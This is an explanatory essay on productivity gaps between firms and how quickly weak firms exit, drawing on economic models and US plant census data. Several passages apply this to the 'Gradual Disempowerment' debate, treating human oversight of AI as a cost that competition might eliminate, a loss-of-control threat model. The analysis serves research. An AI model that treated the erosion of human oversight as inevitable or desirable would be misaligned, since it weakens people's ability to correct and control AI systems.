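# Productivity gaps between firms, reallocation and the speed of firm exit

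## Background: productivity, firm exit and the claim that competition removes human control

Productivity is the amount of output a producer gets from a given amount of input. Economists who compare producers within a narrow industry, such as bakeries, find that some get far more out of their workers, machines and materials than others, and that many of the less productive ones are still in business years later. On the usual account of competition, these weaker producers should lose customers to stronger ones, shrink and eventually close. How quickly this happens matters for economic growth, because a country grows richer partly by moving workers and capital out of firms that use them badly. It also matters in a newer debate about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect competition to eliminate companies that pay to keep people in control of their AI systems, and that forecast depends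 on how quickly firms with higher costs than their rivals shrink or close.

### How economists compute productivity

The simplest measure is labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked, but it leaves out other inputs. Syverson (2010) points out in *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of the field, that two producers with identical technology can have quite different labour productivity if one uses much more machinery. For that reason, researchers often prefer total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all measured inputs (labour, capital, materials and energy) combined.

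Hours of work, ovens and sacks of flour have no common unit, so combining them requires weights. The standard approach starts from a formula called the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A × K^a × L^b × M^c

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and M is materials. The exponents say how strongly output responds to each input: if b is 0.4, then 1 percent more labour yields about 0.4 percent more output. A is TFP, the part of output that the inputs do not account for. Nobody can observe the exponents directly. But if producers keep their costs as low as they can, and if doubling every input doubles output, then each exponent equals that input's share of total cost, and accounts do record costs. Syverson uses such cost-share measures as a first pass in his own work. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersion in Dispersion*, do the same for a set of experimental US government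 statistics on productivity gaps between factories, with energy (E) as a separate input. They write the formula in natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

ln TFP = ln Y − a ln K − b ln L − c ln M − e ln E

They take the weights from the costs of the whole industry, so every factory in an industry has the same ones.

Two invented bakeries show how the calculation goes.

| In one year | East Bakery | West Bakery |
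|---|---|---|
| Loaves baked | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours worked | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Value of ovens and other equipment | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Flour and energy | $120,000 | $80,000 |

East bakes 30 loaves per hour of work and West bakes 20, so East's labour productivity is 1.5 times West's. But East also has twice the equipment and uses 1.5 times as much flour and energy. If an hour of work costs $20 and a year's use of equipment costs one sixth of its value, the two bakeries together spend $200,000 on labour, $200,000 on flour and energy and $100,000 on equipment, which gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The logarithm of the output ratio is ln 1.5, or 0.405. Subtracting 0.4 × ln 1 for labour (zero, since the hours are equal), 0.4 × ln 1.5 for flour and energy (0.162) and 0.2 × ln 2 for equipment (0.139) leaves 0.105, so East's TFP is about 1.11 times West's. Most of East's 50 percent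 lead in labour productivity comes from having more equipment, flour and energy per worker. With the same inputs, East would produce only about 11 percent more than West.

Because of this difference, a loaf costs East $1.91 and West $2.13. If both sell at $2, East makes a profit of about $13,000 a year and West loses the same amount. But West won't necessarily close soon. Its loss includes a charge of about $33,000 for the use of equipment. If the owner bought the ovens long ago and owes nothing on them, West still takes in $20,000 a year more than it pays out for wages, flour and energy, and it can keep baking until an oven needs replacing.

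TFP is a residual, and Syverson calls it "in some ways a measure of our ignorance". If East's bakers are more skilled, or its flour is better in some way that the price does not reflect, East's measured productivity will be higher. Most data sets also record sales in money rather than the number of loaves. Physical productivity measures output in physical units, while revenue productivity measures it in money and so depends on the producer's own prices. If West were the only bakery in its neighbourhood and could charge $2.40 a loaf, its revenue TFP would be about 8 percent higher than East's, even though it bakes no better than before.

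### Log points

Economists usually report productivity gaps in log points. A log point is one hundredth of a natural logarithm, so the gap of 0.105 between the bakeries is 10.5 log points, and their gap in labour productivity is about 41. The difference between two logarithms equals the logarithm of the ratio, so applying the exponential function to the gap gives the ratio, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) explains for its own figures. Log points and percentages are nearly equal for small gaps, but they diverge as the gap grows. A gap of 10 log points is a ratio of 1.105, or 10.5 percent, while 69 log points is a factor of two, 100 is a factor of 2.7, and 139 is a factor of four.

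Log points are convenient because the gap is the same size in either direction. If East's labour productivity is 50 percent above West's, then West's is 33 percent below East's, but the gap is 41 log points either way. Log points can also be added, so if one plant is 20 log points behind a second, and the second is 30 behind a third, the first is 50 behind the third.

Researchers describe the productivity gaps across a whole industry by comparing producers at two percentiles of productivity. The 90-10 ratio is the productivity of the producer at the 90th percentile divided by that of the producer at the 10th. The interquartile ratio uses the 75th and 25th percentiles and is less sensitive to extreme cases.

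### Plants, firms and the ways they disappear

Official statistics distinguish establishments from firms. The Census Bureau, which keeps the main US records, defines an establishment as a fixed physical location where economic activity occurs. Economists who study manufacturing usually call it a plant. A firm consists of all the establishments under common operational control, and may have only one. Large firms often close plants without going out of business, so plant closure and firm closure have different rates and must be measured separately.

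In this field, exit means closure. Under the *BDS Methodology* for the Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics (BDS), an establishment has closed if it had employees in March of one year and none in March of the next, excluding temporary shutdowns. The exit hazard is the probability that a producer operating at the start of a period closes during it. Published exit rates differ slightly from the hazard because the Bureau divides closures by the average number of establishments in the two years, according to its *BDS FAQ*. If a town starts with 100 bakeries, 8 close and 10 open, the hazard is 8 percent and the published rate is 8 divided by 101, or 7.9 percent.

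Several other events look like exit and are not.

When a merger removes a company's name, its operations may continue. The Census Bureau counts a firm as dead only when the firm and all its establishments stop operating, and it excludes companies that disappear through merger or acquisition. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, likewise excludes take-overs, break-ups and restructuring from its count of enterprise deaths. Treating every company that disappears as a failure would overstate how often firms fail, and would include some that were bought because they performed well.

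Shrinkage is a loss of workers or sales by a producer that stays open. The Census Bureau's figure for job destruction includes jobs lost at both shrinking and closing establishments, so it does not show on its own how many establishments have closed.

Bankruptcy is a legal procedure that many firms survive. The U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11* guide explains that a company under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code usually keeps control of its assets and may continue to operate while it proposes a plan to pay its creditors over time. Under Chapter 7, the business liquidates. Closures without bankruptcy are also common. *Deaths of enterprises* (2020), from the French statistical office INSEE, warns against confusing failure with death, because the liquidations that follow a failure are only part of all deaths. For example, a baker who pays the remaining bills and closes the business to retire has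 not failed in the legal sense.

Reallocation, the broadest of these terms, is any movement of workers, capital or sales from one producer to another, including movement that happens when producers open or close. Reallocation occurs if West lays off two bakers and East hires them, or if West closes and its customers switch to East.

### The claim about human oversight

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if AI improves step by step and takes over more and more human work and thought, without ever suddenly seizing power. People now influence the economy and the state explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, for example, and also because companies and governments cannot function without them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the second kind of influence weakens as AI replaces human labour, and that the explicit kind can weaken too.

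Competition between companies is one of the forces Kulveit and colleagues describe. Human oversight means that people review, approve or can reverse what a firm's AI systems decide. A company that insists on it pays for the reviewers' time and waits for their answers, while a rival that lets its systems act alone avoids both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with strict oversight would be at a disadvantage, perhaps one so large that they could no longer compete. Their summary says that those who resist the trend get "displaced" and that decision-makers come under pressure to go along with it.

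The disadvantage can be expressed as a difference in TFP. If reviewers add 5 percent to a firm's costs and nothing to its output, the firm's TFP falls by about 5 log points. If they also catch expensive mistakes, it falls by less, or rises. The argument therefore depends on the size of the disadvantage and the rate at which markets remove firms with a disadvantage of that size.

Tom Davidson raised a version of the second question in his reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He finds the paper too abstract about how anyone would lose control, and asks for concrete thought about "the actual strength of the selection pressure" to compete viciously, compared with people's self-interested reasons not to lose control altogether. He was writing about the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies, not ordinary firms. Later, he accepts more generally that competition between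 companies and between states can push towards harmful policies, and asks how strong it will be. He guesses that it will not be strong enough, because governments can regulate companies, the leading AI companies and states are few, and trustworthy AI could help them reach agreements.

Kulveit replied in a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this picture overstates leaders' control. The person nominally in charge of a large corporation or state is often more its servant than its master, he wrote, and formal power can outlast real power, as with the British tax authority that still collects revenue in the king's name. If he is right, less selection pressure would be enough to overcome leaders' wish to stay in control. The two also disagree about what would be lost. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to AI systems that reliably pursue human interests could be a very good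 outcome, so he does not see the loss of oversight as a disaster in itself.

Neither of them offers a measurement, but for ordinary firms economists have a quantity close to the one Davidson asks about. They call it responsiveness, meaning how much faster a producer grows, or how much less likely it is to close, for a given advantage in productivity. Economists can use an estimate of responsiveness to calculate roughly how many years a 5 percent cost handicap would take to drive a firm out of business.

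### Three routes by which a costly practice disappears

That calculation is incomplete, because a practice can disappear from an industry even if every firm that used it survives. Syverson distinguishes two ways in which competition raises an industry's productivity. One is selection, which moves market share towards efficient producers and sometimes forces less efficient ones to close. The other is improvement within firms, when pressure from rivals leads managers to change how they work. A practice such as human oversight can therefore decline in three ways. The firms that use it can close, they can stay open but lose market share to rivals without it, or they can drop it and stay in business, which is conversion.

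In a hypothetical industry of 100 equal-sized firms, 60 have people review what their AI systems decide. Ten years later, the share of output that people review has fallen from 60 percent to 30 percent. Thirty of the reviewing firms may have closed and been replaced by new firms without reviewers. All 60 may still be open and reviewing, but with half their former share of the market. Or perhaps no firm closed or shrank, and 30 of the reviewing firms stopped employing reviewers. Records would show 30 closures in the first case and none in the other two.

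Evidence about one route is therefore not evidence about the others. If inefficient firms survive for decades, a firm determined to keep its reviewers may have plenty of time, but oversight could still be gone in two years if most managers are not determined. Evidence that firms quickly copy a cheaper method does not show how long a firm that refuses to copy it would last. The routes also interact, because managers who fear closure may convert early, so strong pressure can lead to few closures.

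*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a theoretical model of automation in which an entire industry abandons a practice through conversion alone, without any firm exiting. All firms in the model are identical, so there are no weak ones for competition to remove. Each firm does best by automating, regardless of what the others do, and a voluntary agreement to hold back would collapse because every member would gain by breaking it. The model deals with replacing workers, not with oversight, and it covers a single period, so it has no bearing on speed.

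Syverson describes a model by Holmes, Levine and Schmitz in which any change of method disrupts production for a while. In this model, a firm with little competition loses more from the disruption because it gives up a larger profit on each unit it fails to make. It may therefore put off a change that a firm facing more competition would make at once.

Davidson tried to describe the most plausible version of the threat, and his account includes two of the routes. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt and sell their systems. People who object to where things are going use AI less and start fewer companies, so their part of the economy shrinks. Others join in and then adjust their beliefs to fit what they are doing, which is conversion. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought change on that scale unlikely.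 The self-interest he relies on also affects the routes differently. An owner who values control can refuse to convert for as long as the firm has money, but refusing does not bring back customers who have left for a cheaper rival.

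## Theory: what models of competition predict about weak firms

In the textbook model of perfect competition, all firms sell the same product at one price, which settles at the lowest average cost any firm can achieve. A firm with higher costs loses money and closes. This model cannot explain lasting productivity gaps, so since the early 1980s economists have built others in which weak and strong firms operate side by side. The newer models differ on why some firms are weak, but in all of them a firm closes when its owner would do better by leaving, not simply because a rival is more productive.

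### Firms that learn and firms that change

Jovanovic (1982), in *Selection and the Evolution of Industry*, assumes that owners start out not knowing how efficient their own firms are. Each firm has a true efficiency that never changes, but its results in any period also depend on luck. The owner first assumes that the firm is average and then revises the estimate as results come in. Owners who discover that they are efficient expand, while the others shrink and eventually close. Fontanelli (2023), in *Theories of market selection*, a survey of such models, writes the owner's estimate as:

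Estimate after T periods = (industry average + sum of the firm's T results) ÷ (T + 1)

Suppose average productivity is 100, a new bakery's true productivity is 90, and its owner will close it once their estimate of its productivity falls to 92. If a period is a year and good and bad luck cancel out, the estimate is 95 after one year and 92 after four. Good luck early on would keep the estimate above 92 for longer.

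In this model, therefore, most firms that exit are young. Inefficient firms rarely stay open for decades, because their owners discover the inefficiency and close them long before then. But an owner who learns that the firm is mediocre will keep it open for good if it still earns more than the next best use of the money. Once all owners have finished learning, exit stops and the remaining productivity gaps are permanent.

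Hopenhayn (1992), in *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium*, keeps exit going by letting productivity itself change. A firm pays a fixed cost each period and earns a profit that depends on its current productivity, z. Before seeing next period's productivity, z′, the owner decides whether to stay. Firms that are productive now are more likely to be productive later, but nothing guarantees it. The value of a firm is:

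V(z) = profit(z) + β × max(0, expected V(z′) given z)

The discount factor β is slightly below one, and zero is what the owner gets by leaving. The owner leaves when the expected value of staying falls below zero, which happens below some cutoff level of productivity. A firm exactly at the cutoff expects to lose money next period, but its expected value is zero rather than negative because it might improve later and the owner can still leave if it doesn't. Without the fixed cost, a weak firm could go on producing a tiny amount forever. This cost can be the value a manager's time has elsewhere, as in Hopenhayn's example, rather than a bill.

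The cutoff also depends on the cost of entry. New firms enter until the expected value of entering equals that cost. If the cost rises, fewer firms enter, the product's price stays higher, and weaker incumbents can cover their costs. The cutoff therefore falls, and firms live longer on average. Above a certain entry cost, the industry settles into a state in which no firms enter and every incumbent stays, however weak it becomes.

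### Wider markets

In *The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity* (Melitz, 2003), each firm makes its own variety of a product, and customers regard the varieties as imperfect substitutes. A less productive firm therefore charges more and sells less, but does not lose all its customers. The ratio of two firms' revenues equals the ratio of their productivities raised to the power σ − 1, where σ measures how readily customers switch between varieties. If σ is 4, a firm that is 10 percent less productive than its rival has 27 percent less revenue.

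Every firm also has the same overhead, f, and its profit is its revenue divided by σ, minus f. The cutoff firm breaks even, with revenue of σ × f. If overhead is $50,000 and σ is 4, a firm needs revenue of $200,000 to break even. Each entrant learns its productivity after paying to enter, and those below the cutoff never open. From then on, all firms face the same risk of a fatal shock, such as a natural disaster or a new regulation. A firm just above the cutoff therefore has the same life expectancy as the most productive firm in the industry.

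When the country opens to trade, only the more productive firms export, because only they can recover the fixed cost of finding foreign buyers and meeting foreign standards. These firms expand, and the prospect of export profits draws in new firms. Both need workers, so real wages rise. Firms that could barely cover their overhead no longer can, so the minimum productivity needed to survive rises.

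A wider market has this effect in Melitz's model only because exporting is costly. A larger country has more firms but the same cutoff, and free trade without any costs works just like an increase in size. Nor do imports drive anyone out directly, because the demand function fixes the markup however many rivals there are. Melitz and Ottaviano (2003), in *Market Size, Trade, and Productivity*, choose a demand function that makes customers more sensitive to price as competitors multiply, and then size alone is enough. In one version of their model, the highest unit cost at which a firm can survive is proportional to

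(γ × entry cost ÷ number of consumers)^(1/(k + 2))

where γ measures how different the products are and k describes how costs vary among would-be entrants. With k at 2, doubling the number of consumers lowers the limit by 16 percent. Since two reasonable demand functions give different answers about market size, the effect of a wider market is partly a question for the evidence from trade reforms.

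### Loyal customers and high costs

Owners in these models respond to profit, but firms differ only in productivity, so selection on profit and selection on productivity come to the same thing. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separate the two. Their firms also differ in how much customers like the product and in what they pay for inputs. They combine these differences into a profitability index:

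Index = demand for the firm's product − (input price ÷ productivity)

The first term is the extra amount per unit that customers will pay for this firm's version compared with an average one, and it can be negative. The second is the cost of making one unit. A firm operates only if its index is at or above a cutoff that is the same for the whole industry. Its profit is

(index − cutoff)² ÷ 4γ

and it sets its price at unit cost plus half the distance between its index and the cutoff.

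Two more invented bakeries, Harbour and Station, use labour as their only input. Harbour bakes 10 loaves per hour of work and Station bakes 8, but Station has loyal customers. The table sets 1 ÷ 4γ at 100,000.

| | Harbour | Station |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per loaf, at $20 an hour | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Extra that customers will pay per loaf | $0 | $0.80 |
| Profitability index | −2.00 | −1.70 |
| Yearly profit with the cutoff at −2.20 | $4,000 | $25,000 |
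| Yearly profit with the cutoff at −1.90 | closed | $4,000 |

A cutoff of −2.20 means that a bakery with average appeal cannot sell bread for more than $2.20 a loaf. Harbour charges $2.10 and makes a small profit. Station charges $2.75 and makes a much larger profit, although each loaf costs it 50 cents more to bake. When opening a bakery becomes cheaper, more people try it, and the cutoff rises to −1.90. Harbour would now have to sell below cost, so it closes. Station cuts its price to $2.60 and survives on a thinner margin, but it will close too if the extra its loyal customers will pay drops below 60 cents.

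Before the change, Station took in $22 per hour of work and Harbour $21, so a researcher who saw only sales would have concluded that the market had removed the less productive bakery.

In the index, ten cents of extra cost cancels ten cents of extra willingness to pay. A costly practice such as human oversight therefore lowers a firm's chances of survival only to the extent that customers will not pay for it. Foster and colleagues test the index on US plants that make nearly uniform goods, such as concrete and sugar, and find that both demand and efficiency affect survival.

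### Why competition does not close the gaps

Station has an advantage only because customers do not treat all bread as the same. In the model, the less willing customers are to switch, the lower the cutoff, because their reluctance protects firms with high costs or unappealing products from better rivals.

Sunk entry costs, which a firm cannot recover by leaving, also protect incumbents. A newcomer must expect enough profit to cover them, while an established firm, such as a bakery that already has its ovens, needs only to cover its continuing costs. A more efficient newcomer may therefore stay out of a market even though a less efficient incumbent has no reason to leave.

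Closing can be expensive as well. *Job Turnover and Policy Evaluation* (Hopenhayn and Rogerson, 1993) examines a tax on cutting jobs, and Martinez works through the model in the lecture slides *Advanced Macroeconomics*. A firm that closes must pay the tax on its entire workforce, so the owner compares the value of staying open with a loss rather than with zero. Suppose a firm has ten employees who earn $40,000 each, and the tax is a year's wages. Closing then costs $400,000. At an interest rate of 10 percent, an owner with enough cash would rather lose $35,000 a year indefinitely than pay that at once. The exit cutoff falls, and firms that would otherwise have closed stay open. Firms in no danger of closing also respond less to changes in productivity, because within a certain range it isn't worth hiring or firing anyone. Hopenhayn and Rogerson calculate that a tax of this size would reduce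 total employment by about 2.5 percent.

Poschke (2007) finds that firing costs hamper selection when both continuing and closing firms have to pay them, because they then work like a tax on exit. If only continuing firms pay, the same costs promote selection, because firms can avoid them by closing.

Owners may also keep a firm open because conditions might improve. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, notes that firms tolerate operating losses for long periods, and that the price can fall well below average variable cost without driving them out. He explains this by comparing an open firm to a financial option. It gives its owner the right to profit from a recovery without paying to start again.

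Suppose a slump costs a bakery $10,000 a year, each year brings a one in ten chance that the slump ends for good, and the interest rate is 10 percent. After a recovery, the bakery would earn $20,000 a year. If it stays open, its expected losses before the recovery are worth $55,000 in today's money. Closing would avoid those losses, but reopening would require a new lease, new ovens and new staff. If reopening costs $150,000, the expected cost in today's money is $75,000, because the recovery may be years away, and the owner should stay open. If reopening costs only $80,000, the expected cost is $40,000, and the owner should close now and reopen after the recovery. The slump has a 35 percent chance of lasting more than ten years, and with the higher reopening cost the owner would be right to stay open throughout.

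*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* (1989) shows that higher sunk costs tend to widen the range of conditions in which firms neither enter nor leave. More persistent shocks make established firms more likely to exit, because waiting is worthwhile only if conditions may improve. An owner whose costs are permanently above those of rivals has much less reason to wait, unless demand grows or customers come to value what the extra spending buys.

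### What the models leave open

These models don't determine how many years a weak firm survives. The learning baker in the example took four years to reach a conclusion because Fontanelli's formula gives the industry average the same weight as one period's results. That weight is correct if luck varies as much between periods as true efficiency varies between firms. If the variance of luck is four times as large, the average should count as much as four periods' results, and the baker needs 16 years to reach the same conclusion.

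Hopenhayn and Melitz compare steady states, in which entry balances exit and the industry as a whole no longer changes. Their models can predict whether a lower entry cost or an open border raises the cutoff, but not how long the industry takes to move from one steady state to the other. Melitz assumes the rate at which fatal shocks hit firms. Foster and colleagues say that their framework abstracts from dynamics. Hopenhayn and Rogerson set their model's parameters from firm data to get realistic magnitudes.

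These models also leave out owners who raise a firm's productivity by copying a rival, because they treat productivity as either fixed or subject to chance. They therefore describe only firms that cannot or will not change their methods.

Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, explain that the amount of reallocation in standard models depends on two measurable quantities: how widely firms' productivity shocks vary and how strongly firms respond to them. Higher adjustment costs weaken this response, so weak firms can last longer even when productivity gaps are as wide as before.

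Responsiveness appears most openly in the models of evolutionary economists, a rival school that Fontanelli also surveys. They do without perfectly rational owners and follow firms' growth directly, usually with some version of what they call the replicator equation. In its simplest form it is:

Yearly growth of market share = A × (firm's productivity − industry average) ÷ industry average

If A is 1, a firm that stays 10 percent below the average loses 10 percent of its remaining share each year and half its original share in less than seven years. If A is 0.1, the firm takes 69 years to lose half. The theory is consistent with either value, so A can only be estimated from data on actual firms.

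## Plant censuses: how large the gaps are and how long they last

Every five years the Census Bureau collects figures on sales, workers, materials and equipment from nearly every factory in the United States, and it can link a plant's records from one census to the next. Economists can measure the productivity gaps between plants in an industry from a single census, and they can use the linked records to see whether the less productive plants stay that way.

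### How far apart plants are

Syverson (2003), in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion*, used the 1977 census to compare about 200,000 plants within 443 narrow industries. He left out the smallest plants, mostly those with fewer than five employees, because the Census Bureau had estimated most of their figures. In the average industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of TFP produced 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile with the same measured inputs, a gap of 65.1 log points.

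The size of the gap depends on the measure and on how much of the industry it covers:

| Average ratio within industries, 1977 | 75th to 25th percentile | 90th to 10th | 95th to 5th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added per employee | 1.9 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| TFP, with industry-wide weights | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| TFP, with each plant's own weights | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Value added is sales minus the cost of materials, parts and energy. The gaps in value added per employee are the widest, partly because plants differ in their equipment. The two rows for TFP differ only in where the weights come from. Weights based on a plant's own costs reflect its technology, but mistakes in its accounts then distort the weights as well as the inputs. Syverson's 2010 survey quotes the lower figure, 1.92, and describes US gaps as small by international standards, since average 90-10 ratios in China and India exceed five.

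### Why some industries have wider gaps

The theoretical models imply that gaps should be narrower where customers can easily switch between producers, and Syverson tested this prediction. Ice is much the same everywhere, but it is expensive to transport, so an inefficient ice plant can keep its local customers even if a better one operates a few hundred miles away. Brands, specialised products, delivery times and personal relationships with buyers also discourage switching. Where switching is easy, high-cost plants should close, which should also raise the productivity of the median plant.

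Nobody has measured customers' willingness to switch in hundreds of industries, so Syverson used indirect measures. These were the value of an industry's goods per pound, the variety of its products and the share of sales spent on advertising. Value per pound matters because goods worth more per pound are cheaper to ship relative to their price. As he expected, productivity gaps were narrower where goods were worth more per pound and wider where products were more varied. They also tended to be wider in industries that advertised heavily, which suggests that brands protect weak producers.

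These effects are modest. An industry whose goods were worth four times as much per pound had median productivity about 10 percent higher, but its TFP gap was only a fifth of a standard deviation narrower. Together, the three measures explain 7 to 12 percent of the differences in dispersion between industries. The true influence of substitutability may be larger, since Syverson had no data on things like buyers' relationships with their suppliers. He acknowledges that the cause could also run the other way, because an inefficient plant has a reason to make its product distinctive.

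Syverson also found wider gaps in industries where a new plant needed more capital relative to the size of the market, which fits the models' prediction that sunk entry costs protect weak incumbents. But industries with more imports also tended to have wider gaps, whereas Melitz's model implies narrower ones. Syverson suggests that foreign producers may choose to enter industries with many weak domestic firms.

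### Official figures since 1987

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How does productivity vary by establishment?* (2024) gives yearly figures for 86 manufacturing industries, which it produces jointly with the Census Bureau. The main ones are interquartile gaps:

| Average interquartile gap, in log points (ratio in brackets) | 1987 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, all plants counted equally | 85 (2.3) | 95 (2.6) |
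| Output per hour, plants weighted by hours worked | 75 (2.1) | 94 (2.6) |
| TFP, all plants counted equally | 46 (1.6) | 53 (1.7) |
| TFP, plants weighted by their inputs | 46 (1.6) | 49 (1.6) |

More than three decades of competition did not narrow these gaps. The TFP gap grew by 7 log points with all plants weighted equally but by only 3 with larger plants weighted more heavily, so much of the widening probably occurred among small plants.

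The trend in the unweighted figures is less certain than it looks from the two end years. The average gap in output per hour fell from 99 log points in 2018 to 85 in 2019, the same as in 1987, then rose to 96 in 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns against reading much into such swings, because plants rotate in and out of the underlying survey. The weighted series is steadier and gives better evidence of a long-term rise.

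The official gaps are also wider than Syverson's. His interquartile gap in TFP was 29 log points in 1977, against 46 in the official figures for 1987. Much of the difference may come from the classification, since the official figures use 86 industries and Syverson used 443 narrower ones. Beverages, for example, are a single official industry that includes soft drinks, bottled water, ice, beer, wine and spirits, so part of its gap is between breweries and ice plants. Its interquartile ratio for TFP was 2.0 in 1987, 3.3 in 2000 and 1.8 in 2021. Among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers, the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 throughout. An industry with wide gaps can still improve. The beverage industry's overall TFP rose by 23 percent over the period, while that of the body and trailer makers rose by 2 percent.

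In 2025 the two agencies extended the series to shops. The Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* now includes retail figures for every fifth year from 1987 to 2017, though only for output per hour. Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2025), in *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion*, find that the least productive stores fell further behind those in the middle. When they weight stores by employment, however, gaps in the middle of the distribution narrow over time, which means that a growing share of retail work took place in stores of similar productivity. They connect this with the growth of chains, whose stores have similar productivity to one another.

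### Following the same plants

A wide gap in one year could be mostly luck, with different plants at the bottom the next year. Researchers can check this with a transition matrix. They rank an industry's plants by productivity, divide them into fifths, and record where the plants in each fifth are some years later.

In *Productivity Dynamics in Manufacturing Plants*, Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992) tracked the TFP of plants in 23 US industries. The table shows what happened to the plants that were in the top and bottom fifths in 1972, in rounded percentages weighted by employment.

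| Position later | Top fifth in 1972: by 1977 | Top fifth in 1972: by 1982 | Bottom fifth in 1972: by 1977 | Bottom fifth in 1972: by 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 61 | 42 | 14 | 8 |
| Second fifth | 15 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Third fifth | 7 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Fourth fifth | 6 | 8 | 16 | 15 |
| Bottom fifth | 5 | 13 | 32 | 38 |
| In another industry | 4 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Closed | 2 | 7 | 6 | 12 |

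Most plants that began at the top were still in the top two fifths a decade later, whereas pure luck would have spread the surviving plants evenly across the fifths. Weak plants were more mobile over five years, and about 30 percent of them reached the top two fifths. After ten years, closed plants made up only 12 percent of the bottom group, while 54 percent of the group was in the bottom two fifths. Small plants closed more often, so a simple count of plants would show more closures.

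Persistence varies across plants and over time. Bartelsman and Dhrymes (1992), in *Productivity Dynamics*, built similar matrices for large plants making machinery, electrical equipment and instruments between 1972 and 1986. They found that a plant's chances of moving up or down the productivity rankings depended on its industry and age. Baily and colleagues also found less persistence at the top in the 1980s, when a strong dollar exposed US manufacturers to tougher foreign competition.

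Long, Dziczek and colleagues (2008), in *Wage and productivity stability in U.S. manufacturing plants*, followed all US factories with at least 20 employees from 1987 to 1997. They ranked plants by value added per hour across all of manufacturing, not within each industry. Of the plants that survived, 35 percent were in the same fifth at both dates and 28 percent had moved by more than one fifth. If a plant's two rankings were unrelated, these figures would be 20 and 48 percent. In the earlier TFP data from Baily and colleagues, for 1972 to 1982, they were 30 and 35 percent. Baily and colleagues called the persistence in their data striking, whereas Long and colleagues, who found somewhat more of it, stressed how much plants moved. Some of this movement means little, because plants in the middle of the ranking are so close together that a small change can move one into the next fifth.

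### How fast a gap fades

Autocorrelation expresses persistence as a single number. It is the correlation between plants' relative productivity in one year and the same plants' relative productivity in a later year. When the spread of productivity is stable, it is also the fraction of a gap that remains, on average, after that time. In the simplest model:

Gap next year = ρ × gap this year + new luck

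Syverson's survey puts ρ, the average share of a productivity gap that remains after one year, at about 0.6 to 0.8. With a ρ of 0.8, a plant that is 30 log points behind will on average be 24 behind after one year, 19 after two and 15 after three. The half-life of a gap is ln 0.5 ÷ ln ρ, which is 3.1 years when ρ is 0.8 and 1.4 years when it is 0.6.

Foster and colleagues compared their plants five years apart and converted the results into yearly persistence rates (ρ) of about 0.75 to 0.80. A plant's advantage in demand lasted even longer than its advantage in productivity. Baily and colleagues found that about 0.3 of a TFP gap remained after five years, which implies a yearly ρ of nearly 0.8. The full persistence is probably higher, because their estimate controls for plant size, wages and the productivity of the owner's other plants, which also change slowly.

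A half-life of three years suggests that most weak plants soon catch up. That can be badly wrong if some plants are permanently better than others, because of their location or management, for example. Suppose that 20 of the 30 log points are permanent, and that the other 10 are temporary and fade with a ρ of 0.4. After a year the gap is 20 + 4 = 24 log points, exactly as before, but the two cases then diverge:

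| Years later | Whole gap fades, ρ = 0.8 | Two thirds of the gap is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 |

Ábrahám and White (2006), in *The Dynamics of Plant-Level Productivity in U.S. Manufacturing*, estimated a model in which every plant has its own permanent productivity level and only deviations from that level fade. They had enough years of data for 19,552 plants, most of them large, and found an average ρ of 0.37 to 0.41. Syverson cites a later version of this study in support of his range of 0.6 to 0.8. The lower figure implies that half the effect of a typical piece of bad luck disappears within a year, as the plant returns to its own level. That level may be far below its rivals', so a lower ρ does not mean that weak plants catch up sooner.

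Comparisons over longer periods show how much of a gap is permanent. If ρ is 0.8, the correlation after ten years should be 0.11, but it was 0.42 in the median industry group that Long and colleagues studied. Their measure somewhat exaggerates the persistence of TFP because it also reflects how much equipment each plant has and their industry groups are broad. Even so, Dwyer's study of US textile plants, summarised by Ábrahám and White, found that productivity differences had a half-life of roughly 10 to 20 years. The five-year comparisons by Foster and colleagues fit the faster decay implied by a ρ of 0.8 better. A reasonable range for the half-life of a TFP gap is therefore three to twenty years, depending on the industry and the method.

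These rates do not apply to a disadvantage that an owner chooses to keep. If a firm pays every year for human oversight that its rivals do without, and gets nothing in return, the resulting part of its productivity gap will not fade the way a gap caused by bad luck does.

Closures distort the estimates as well, because a correlation between two years can include only plants that were open in both. Ten bakeries might all be 30 log points behind the industry average. If five of them are 10 behind five years later and the other five are 50 behind, the average gap is still 30. But if the five worst have closed, only the other five remain in the data, and the gap appears to have shrunk by two thirds. A researcher would wrongly conclude that weak bakeries tend to recover.

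Attrition on this scale is realistic. Within ten years, more than half of the plants in Long and colleagues' bottom fifth had dropped out of the data because they had closed, left manufacturing or shrunk below 20 employees. Thirty-eight percent of the top fifth had also dropped out, so productivity alone cannot explain why plants disappear.

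## Measurement tests and field experiments: whether the gaps are real

Part of a measured productivity gap may come from how productivity is measured rather than from real differences in efficiency. Managers misread census forms or leave questions blank, and high prices or skilled workers can make a plant look more efficient than it is. Economists have used the data to test each of these explanations. They have also run field experiments that change how people work in factories, which show more directly whether a plant could produce more from the same inputs.

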